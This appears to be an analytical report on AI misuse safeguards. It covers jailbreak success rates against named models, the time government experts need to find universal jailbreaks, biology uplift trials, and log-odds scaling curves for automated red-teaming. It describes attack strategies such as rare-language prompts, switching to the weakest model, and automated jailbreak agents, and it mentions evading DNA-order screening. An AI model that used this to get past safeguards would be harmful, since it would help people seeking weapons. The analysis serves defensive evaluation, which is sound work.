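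Gray Swan collects adaptive attacks from its public contests, and its tracker covers more recent models than FAR.AI's. In its tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Because these figures are chances per attempt, not counts of universal jailbreaks, they don't show whether either model is more or less secure than its predecessor was in July.

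### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has some of the most skilled testers whose results are public. It measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. By late 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

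| System | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | Cyber | Within hours in some cases |

The two biology results are the best evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. A publicly known weakness was enough to get past the earlier system's safeguards, but the expert had to invent a new attack for the later system, which took about 40 times as long. The Institute doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies rather than being two versions of one product. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours but gives no figure.

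The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. According to OpenAI's own documentation, cited by the security company Penligent, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further work to turn up similar ones.

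FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be partly because it tested them after OpenAI's fixes, but the Institute's testers could also invent attacks and refine them against the model, which FAR.AI's panel could not do. Even at $500 an hour, an expert who needs six hours would cost $3,000, far less than FAR.AI's $14,200 bound for a random search, so the main difficulty for an attacker is finding such an expert.

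Time to jailbreak is an imperfect measure. The testers gain experience and build better software, so six hours in 2026 may represent a stronger safeguard than six hours in 2025 did. Each figure comes from a small team that might have been lucky or unlucky. The record is also incomplete because the Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

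The Institute found almost no connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Scores on a science benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks from a public competition. The Institute thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into it. A curve that predicts jailbreak success from the capability gap may therefore fit models on their own better than products with several layers of protection.

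### Attackers can switch models

Someone whose request Claude refuses can try it on Grok a minute later, whereas a child who can't open a medicine bottle rarely has other bottles of the same medicine to try. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race to find a model that complies before the attacker loses patience or attracts attention.

Society's protection against a given misuse depends on the cheapest model to jailbreak among those able to help with it. In FAR.AI's cost table, jailbreaking that model costs $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyberattacks. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break, neither figure would change. In biology, all four models resisted the random search, so a weakness in any one of them could greatly reduce the protection that the others provide.

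The weaker model has to be good enough for the task. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so its cheapest jailbreak may give worse advice than a more expensive one. On general benchmarks, the difference in quality often appears small. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found that the latest flagship models averaged between about 38% and 53% on performance, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5.

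The weakest model can also change quickly. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later ranked Grok 4.7 third, with a security score of 93. One developer's improvement removes an easy option for attackers, but it helps only until they find the next-weakest model.

Open-weight models are harder to fix because their developers can't patch copies already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

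That lag is also the best argument for strong safeguards on the leading models. When only one or two models have a dangerous capability, attackers have no other model to use, so the safeguards on those models determine how hard the capability is to misuse. The Institute calls the time before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix vulnerable software or governments can tighten controls. On its latest figures, the buffer for cyber capabilities is four to seven months.

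To check whether its model is still more capable than open-weight models in a harmful domain, a developer can have testers send the same harmful requests to the best open-weight model, with its refusals removed, as a control. Experts then grade both models' answers for accuracy. If the open model's answers are as good, a stronger safeguard on the developer's model will prevent little misuse in that domain.

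## Measuring how much a model helps an unskilled person

Someone who gets past a model's safeguards and obtains accurate instructions for a weapon still has to make it, and most people have never worked in a laboratory. The difficulty of the work therefore gives some protection even when every other safeguard has failed. This protection depends on novices being less capable than experts, and a model can narrow that gap by giving novices expert advice. An uplift trial measures how much of the protection remains.

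### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who lack the relevant skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models, while the other has only ordinary resources, usually the internet. If people chose their own group, the most motivated or able might pick the model, and researchers couldn't tell how much of any difference in results was due to the model.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so both groups attempt a harmless task that needs many of the same skills. The scorers don't know who had the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how two couriers collected laboratory samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone scored them. The participants inevitably know which group they are in, which may affect how hard they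 try.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group takes some effort now that search engines show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries on the study's laptops and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted occasionally using AI tools.

The trial also needs a benchmark, such as experts' scores on the same task or a pass mark set in advance. A model that raises novices' success rate from 1% to 4% quadruples it, but 96 in 100 still fail.

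### Biologists writing plans with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two trials of a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence, so the trials measured how much the model helped people who already knew a lot of biology.

In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Every protocol in every group had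 at least one critical error.

These groups are very small, and Anthropic does not mention assigning people to them at random. In an earlier trial, users of Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than users of its successor. The Opus 4.5 users had four days to spend their 16 hours instead of three, which could explain the difference, but chance could explain it just as well. A gap of one or two errors between groups of ten is weak evidence about which model helps more.

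In the other trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and that the results resembled those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic describes no comparison group for this trial, so the results don't show how much of the plans' quality came from the model.

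### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials of real novices, both published in February 2026, gave very different results with models from about the same time.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems they solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that also had scores from experts, novices with models did better than experts without them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have caught up with more time. Assignment to the two groups was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without a model.

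Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial with the research group Active Site. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the trial seemed necessary because in early 2025 o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether novices could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without an instructor in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without access (6.6%).

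| Trial | Participants | Time | Models | Outcome | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, virology protocol | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model, 6 with the internet | 16 hours | Mythos Preview | 4.3 critical errors out of 18, significantly better protocols than the internet group | Very small groups |
| Anthropic, biology scenario | 10 PhD-level biologists | Up to 16 hours | Mythos Preview | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | No comparison group described |
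| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Several, mostly from the first half of 2025 | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 8 weeks | Several, mostly from the first half of 2025 | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

Completing all three core tasks was hard, and the group with models did slightly better on most less demanding measures. In cell culture, the basic skill of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group.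 They then pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The 4.16 from the computer trial is not directly comparable with this 1.42. Zhang and colleagues' figure is an odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) in the two groups, where p is the success rate, while the laboratory figure compares the success rates themselves. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies the success rate by about 3.4. At the same 5% starting rate, the lower end of the odds-ratio interval, 2.63, converts to about 2.4, which is inside the interval from the laboratory. Models probably did help more at the computer than at the bench, but the two trials conflict less than a direct comparison of 4.16 and 1.42 would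 suggest.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Researchers disagree about why the laboratory gains were smaller, and the reason affects how long the protection will last. If novices failed because they lacked hands-on practice, better advice will help them only a little, but if the advice was wrong, each new model may help them more.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skill comes from working beside a mentor and includes muscle memory and sense memory that nobody can get by reading. Some of the trial's results support this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, presumably because videos show what the hands should do. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI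 a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The opposing view is that basic laboratory skills are easier to learn than people assume, and may be enough for misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The cell culture result supports this view. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet.

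The most detailed evidence comes from a reanalysis of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It draws on the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the group with models, and concentrates on a task that began with planning at a computer. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had suggested that poor technique was the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 people it counted as having the right materials succeeded. But many of those 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

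Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 were following an unworkable plan at the end, 17 had a workable plan but failed at the bench, and 12 succeeded. Bad planning stopped more people than bad technique did, although planning needed no manual skill and was where a model should have been most useful. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who had one, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The real number would probably be lower, because people who planned well may also have been more careful workers. Still, 17 of the 29 people with workable plans failed, so Olvera's point holds for many of them.

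Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. But newer models still have trouble choosing what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria in September 2026. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints brought out knowledge the agents had failed to use. An experienced scientist might supply such a hint in passing, but a novice would not know which one to give.

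The two kinds of trial also require different amounts of motivation. A written task takes an afternoon or two, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks and involved repeated failure. Twenty-five of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, although they were paid by the hour and could earn a bonus for completing the study. Of the 77 people with models, 17 never requested materials for the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied. A model may make it easier to begin, since people with models started more of the tasks. A determined attacker might persist for much longer than a paid volunteer, with or without a model.

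Both sides could be right, but about different years. In 2025 a novice had to overcome both bad advice from models and a lack of manual skill, and the advice has improved since. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would show how much the better advice helps.

### How to read a null result

"No significant difference" can mean that a model doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to show that it does. Readers can tell which by checking how large an effect the trial would probably have detected.

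Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27% for the same groups. Only four people finished in one group and five in the other. A trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had.

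The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, and also with the roughly twofold increase that the forecasters expected. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but the trial does not show that they were wrong about the ratio.

The age of the models tested also matters. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results came out six months later. Participants could use GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, Zhang and colleagues' novices averaged 27.7% with mid-2025 models, and experts averaged 22.2%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 57.4% for Mythos Preview working alone. New releases don't always bring such gains. In December 2026, SecureBio described GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results as mixed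 compared with earlier models. Still, a null result from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and describes a shortage of capable staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

Participants may also not have known how to use the models well. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, which is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In the computer trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one set of laboratory biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with models scored 42.2%. Trials with inexperienced users may therefore understate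 how much the same models would help people who have used them daily for years.

Other features of the laboratory trial have the opposite effect. Participants did not have to find a laboratory or obtain the materials, and the researchers had divided the work into separate tasks. The models also ran without safety classifiers, so participants did not have to bypass them. However, participants could not use the models outside the sessions or ask another person for help. GovAI says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

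The task itself can also be why a trial finds no gain. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit on one long virology exercise, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key research paper, so neither had to search for it. If that explains the result, much of a model's help to novices is in finding the right source, and a trial that gives everyone the source won't measure that help. But part of the instructions was also missing by accident, so the result is hard to interpret.

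### Why developers set thresholds by help to novices

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk concerns whether a model can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold concerns whether a model can help expert-backed teams create something far worse than past catastrophes.

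The lower threshold focuses on novices because there are so many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the expertise for some attack, 10 million have a basic technical education, and one in 100,000 people in each group wants to carry it out. There would be about 100 malicious novices, but only about a 10% chance of at least one malicious expert. If a model raised each novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.1 to 5. Raising each expert's chance from 50% to 100% would add only 0.05 expected successes.

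Experts can still pose the more urgent risk, since they need less help and may reach a dangerous level sooner. More than a dozen specialists tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and their median rating was that it saves an expert meaningful time. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials now that measure how much models help experts.

Estimating how much a measured uplift changes risk takes further guesswork. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial would mean. They associated that result with a human-caused outbreak being twice as likely. The risk presumably rises less than fivefold because novices with models account for only part of it.

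Anthropic's own trials are a poor test of its novice threshold, because the participants had PhD-level training. Those who used Mythos Preview made about four critical errors, and the model averaged 4.0 over five runs when it wrote the protocol as an agent without a participant. The biologists' training may therefore have added little, in which case a novice who simply copied the model's answer would do nearly as well on paper. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether the model crosses the novice threshold, and applied strong classifiers anyway. This seems wise, since a trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish cannot give much warning. GovAI likewise urges companies to develop their safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

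### When novices have expert help

A safeguard that stops only novices can be adequate if the people who can defeat it already have the expertise and so gain little from the model. Once a model can give a novice expert help, each novice who gets past the safeguard gains much more.

The number of additional successful attacks that a model makes possible is roughly

n × s × (m − b),

where n is the number of novices who try, s is the share who get past the safeguard, m is a novice's chance of completing the task with the model and b is the chance without it. If m − b rises from one percentage point to five, s has to fall to a fifth of its old value just to keep the harm constant. A safeguard that was good enough at 90% resistance would then need 98%, even if attackers had become no better at jailbreaking.

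Anyone using a trial's estimate of m − b should consider the upper end of the interval as well as the best estimate. In the laboratory trial, the best estimate for the core tasks was slightly negative, which alone would imply that no safeguard was needed. But the approximate 95% interval runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so a safeguard should be adequate even if m − b is six points.

A novice with better advice still needs materials. The laboratory trial supplied them, so it did not measure how well restricting access to them would stop a novice. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, which can stop even people who have a perfect protocol. This barrier still relies partly on the attacker lacking skill, because a skilled attacker might disguise an order. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could not reliably design orders that both evaded screening and worked, but the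 screening will need retesting as models improve.

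## Expressing the gap as one number

Most of the tests described so far give percentages, such as the shares of adults and children who can open a cap. Checking whether a gap has narrowed since the last test requires turning each pair of percentages into one number. Simply subtracting one from the other is misleading near the ends of the scale. A one-point drop in the share of attacks a classifier misses is a small change if it goes from 50% to 49%, but a drop from 2% to 1% halves the number that get through.

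### The log-odds scale

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

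Adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In log-odds, the first classifier's miss rate fell by 0.04 and the second's by 0.70, which much more closely reflects how much each change matters.

A success rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. Testers who see no successes can convert the upper bound on the success rate instead. For example, the 0.3% bound for random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gives log-odds of about −5.8.

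Log-odds are useful here mainly because of a simple model that the statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for scoring exams:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty.

The model puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%, as explained in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the model to a physics survey. Researchers now use the same model for AI, with language models as the students and benchmark questions as the exam questions.

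When two parties attempt the same task, subtracting one's log-odds of success from the other's removes the task's difficulty, since (A − D) − (B − D) = A − B. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this step to compare how well a model answers the same question in different languages. For a safeguard, the gap therefore depends on the two groups of people and not on how stiff the cap is.

### The gap a child-resistant cap needs

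At the pass marks in CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, 90% for adults and 20% for children over ten minutes, the log-odds are 2.197 and −1.386. The least separation the standard accepts is therefore

2.197 − (−1.386) = 3.58.

The regulations don't use log-odds, but the figure can be calculated from their pass marks. The same calculation gives 3.93 for the first five minutes, when at most 15% of children may succeed.

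Suppose a manufacturer stiffens the spring of a cap that only just passes, which lowers everyone's log-odds of opening it by one. Adult success then falls from 90% to 77% and child success from 20% to 8%. The cap now fails the adult test, although the gap is still 3.58. If a mechanism separates the two groups by only 3.0, no spring will make it pass, because a stiffness that lets 90% of adults open it would also let 31% of children open it.

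The cap that jams at random has a gap of zero, no matter how many children it keeps out. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission tested newer reclosable designs, at least 95% of older adults and at most 3% of children succeeded, which gives a gap of at least 6.4, well above the minimum.

The choice of panel can change the gap a lot. On the hardest cap in the Commission's 1980s data, the gap between people aged 18 to 45 and those aged 61 to 75 is 1.84, about half the gap the standard requires between adults and children.

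Reporting the gap to two decimals also overstates its precision. If 90 of 100 adults and 40 of 200 children open a package, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2.8 to 4.3. Most of that uncertainty comes from the adult panel, which is half the size of the child panel and has a result closer to the end of the percentage scale.

The adults and children also do slightly different tasks, so difficulty does not cancel exactly. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, adults have less time, must also close the package, and get only its printed instructions, with no demonstration. With ten minutes, a demonstration and nothing to close, more adults would pass, so 3.58 probably understates the gap between the groups on the children's task.

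### More than 600 attackers and targets

Adults and children can both try to open a cap, but in a jailbreak one party attacks and the other defends, so they have no success rates on a shared task to subtract. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, by Alexander Panfilov and colleagues, instead measures both models on a separate test, MMLU-Pro, which is a broad set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's. A positive gap means the attacker is the more capable model, so a large gap is bad for the defender, whereas for caps a large gap is good.

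*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested how well one model could get harmful answers out of another, using four kinds of automated attack that imitate how human red-teamers work. The first version covered more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 covers more than 600, with 29 targets. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

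Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line to each target's results. The median line is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The −0.79 corresponds to a success rate of 31% when the two models are equally capable. The multiplier, 1.73, determines how quickly that rate changes as the capability gap changes. In Rasch's model the multiplier would be one, but MMLU-Pro doesn't test jailbreaking, so a point of difference on it need not equal a point of difference in attacks.

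Take a target that scores 0.80 on MMLU-Pro and an attacker that scores 0.62. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.49, so the gap is −0.90. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.34, or a success rate of about 9%. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 65% |
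| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 54% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 31% |

The line also gives the attacker score for a chosen success rate. The target scoring 0.80 would match the 80% resistance of a child-resistant cap only if its attackers scored no higher than about 0.74. An attacker scoring 0.86 would succeed half the time. Those two attackers are twelve points apart on a knowledge test, which is a small margin for a safeguard that has to last for years.

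### Whose progress matters

In the first three rows of the table, the target stays the same while the attacker improves, and the attack success rate rises from 9% to 65%. A company that leaves the same model in a product for two years faces the same problem, because customers can by then attack it with better models. The same applies to an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. Panfilov and colleagues warn that increasingly capable open models raise the risk to existing systems for this reason.

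The next three rows keep the attacker fixed while the target improves from 0.70 to 0.90, and the attacker's success rate falls from 54% to 10%. In the last row, both sides improve equally and the rate returns to 31%. A safeguard therefore erodes if it stays the same while attackers improve, but it may get stronger when the developer updates both the model and its safeguards.

"May" is necessary because each line describes one target. Using the median line to predict how a new model will do assumes that its developer trained it to resist attacks about as well as the typical model in the study. Greater capability does not guarantee that resistance. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on models ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, mostly on simple classification tasks such as spotting spam. Among models with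 no special safety training, larger ones were more resistant on only some tasks. When the task was judging whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, one model was easier to fool than another even though it was more than 50 times larger.

Howe and colleagues also trained models on examples of attacks and compared the computing power each side used. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, though, and if that continues, attacking very large models with this training could eventually take more computing power than defending them. The models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear whether that point has arrived.

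Results for commercial models are mixed too. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on the newer ones. That is encouraging, but the developers of the newer models had more time to train against these methods.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reports the opposite case, in which a newer model was easier to attack than the one it replaced. The same attack, a single persuasive message with no second try, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. The rise is 2.97 on the log-odds scale. At the median slope of 1.73, an attacker would have to gain about 1.7 in capability to produce that rise against an unchanged target, roughly the distance from a score of 0.62 to one of 0.90. A developer who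 replaces a model therefore can't assume the new one is as resistant as the old one, and has to repeat the attacks on it.

A more capable target model can also do more harm when an attack succeeds. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The tax was smaller for more capable models, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Most of the 28 would not get past the classifiers on Anthropic's current products, but the paper points to one attack that gets past them without a meaningful tax.

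In the table, replacing a target that scores 0.80 with one that scores 0.90 cuts an attacker's success from 31% to 10%. If each success on the new model gives a novice more than about three times as much help, the expected harm still goes up.

### What the curve gets wrong

Early models in Meta's Llama family resisted attacks far better than the curve predicted from their knowledge scores, most likely because of their safety training. That training would lower the −0.79 intercept for those models without changing how much they know. At the median slope, lowering the intercept by 1.73 protects a target model as much as a full point of extra capability, so a developer can compensate for an ageing model with better safeguards, at least for a while.

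Some models look robust because they are too weak for the jailbreak to work. *JailMeter* found that small models often failed to follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. These count as failed attacks, even though the model neither recognised the attack nor refused it. A larger version that understood the instructions could be easier to exploit, which is the opposite of what the curve predicts.

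The Llama results also help explain an apparent conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Panfilov and colleagues' curve applies to one target at a time, with attackers of varying ability. The Institute compared targets whose developers had put very different amounts of work into safety, so both findings can be right. The curve is better for estimating how much a particular model's resistance will fall as attackers improve than for guessing which of two models is safer.

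#### The choice of judge

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks written in languages that are rare in training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when software checked the answers for certain keywords and 2.7% of the time when another language model graded them. Those results are 6.8 apart on the log-odds scale. At a slope of 1.73, this change of judge has the same effect as 3.9 points of capability, more than twice the difference between the weakest and strongest attackers in the table.

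The result also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request 100 times without changing the wording, and by the language model's grading, half of the requests eventually got a harmful answer. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two of the attacks. The −0.79 therefore applies only to the judges and attempts used in the original study. A developer who uses another judge needs to fit a new line, and should use the same judge for every retest.

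#### A test near its ceiling

The best models now score close to the top of MMLU-Pro, where log-odds exaggerate small errors. Going from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, but going from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 0.23. This is a problem because Panfilov and colleagues did not have scores measured the same way for open and closed models. A discrepancy of a point or two, perhaps from a differently worded prompt, hardly matters in the middle of the scale but could noticeably change the gap between two leading models.

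Mistakes in the answer key can also keep the measured gap fixed while the real gap changes. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 95%, and so would any later model, even if it were much better at jailbreaking.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way round the ceiling. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks of varying difficulty, using the formula

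log-odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty),

with a separate slope and difficulty for each benchmark. Easy benchmarks distinguish the weak models and hard ones the strong models, and the overlap between them puts all the models on one scale. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for instance, come out at 2.28 and 2.51 at their high settings. On WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, the formula predicts scores of 90.7% and 92.5% for them, which could easily pass for a tie. But the difference in capability is about a fifth of the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

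The formula also shows that a gap measured on one benchmark depends on that benchmark's slope. Subtracting two models' log-odds cancels the difficulty but not the slope, so the same two models can be 0.5 apart on one test and 1.0 apart on another. Someone who replaces MMLU-Pro with Ho and colleagues' scale would therefore have to re-estimate the values 1.73 and −0.79.

#### General knowledge and skill at attacking

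A model's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro predicted its success as an attacker better than its scores on the natural sciences did. This makes sense for attacks that imitate human red-teamers, since they rely heavily on persuasion. Two models with the same overall score may therefore perform quite differently as attackers if one is good at psychology and the other at chemistry. Panfilov and colleagues want developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are, which would test this ability more directly than a knowledge exam does.

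A single ability score can't capture such differences, because it ranks models in the same order on every task. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends Rasch's model by placing models and questions on a kind of map. A model does worse than its overall ability suggests on questions far from it. For safeguards, a similar map might show that one attacker does unusually well against a certain kind of filter. Drawing this map would take many more test results, so for most developers a separate gap for each kind of attack is probably more practical.

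Training a model specifically to attack other models further weakens the link between its general knowledge and how well it attacks. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes models with only a billion parameters that learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make much larger models misbehave. A model that small would do poorly on a knowledge test, so the curve would wrongly predict that it posed little threat.

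Reports of very successful automated attackers need careful reading, however. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine others in conversation, without further human involvement. The reported success rate across all combinations was 97.14%, which looks far above anything in the table. But this figure probably counts a request as answered if any of the 36 pairings got an answer, because there were 70 harmful requests and 97.14% is exactly 68 out of 70. If the pairings were independent, an average success rate of 10% per pairing would be enough to reach 97%. The result is still worrying, because a real attacker can try several models too, but it doesn't contradict the curve.

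The curve's prediction that people will become ineffective attackers depends on the same assumption about general ability, and on human capability staying fixed while targets improve. Government experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in new models in 2026, sometimes within hours. They were specialists with their own software, so a knowledge test would be a poor measure of how well they could attack a model.

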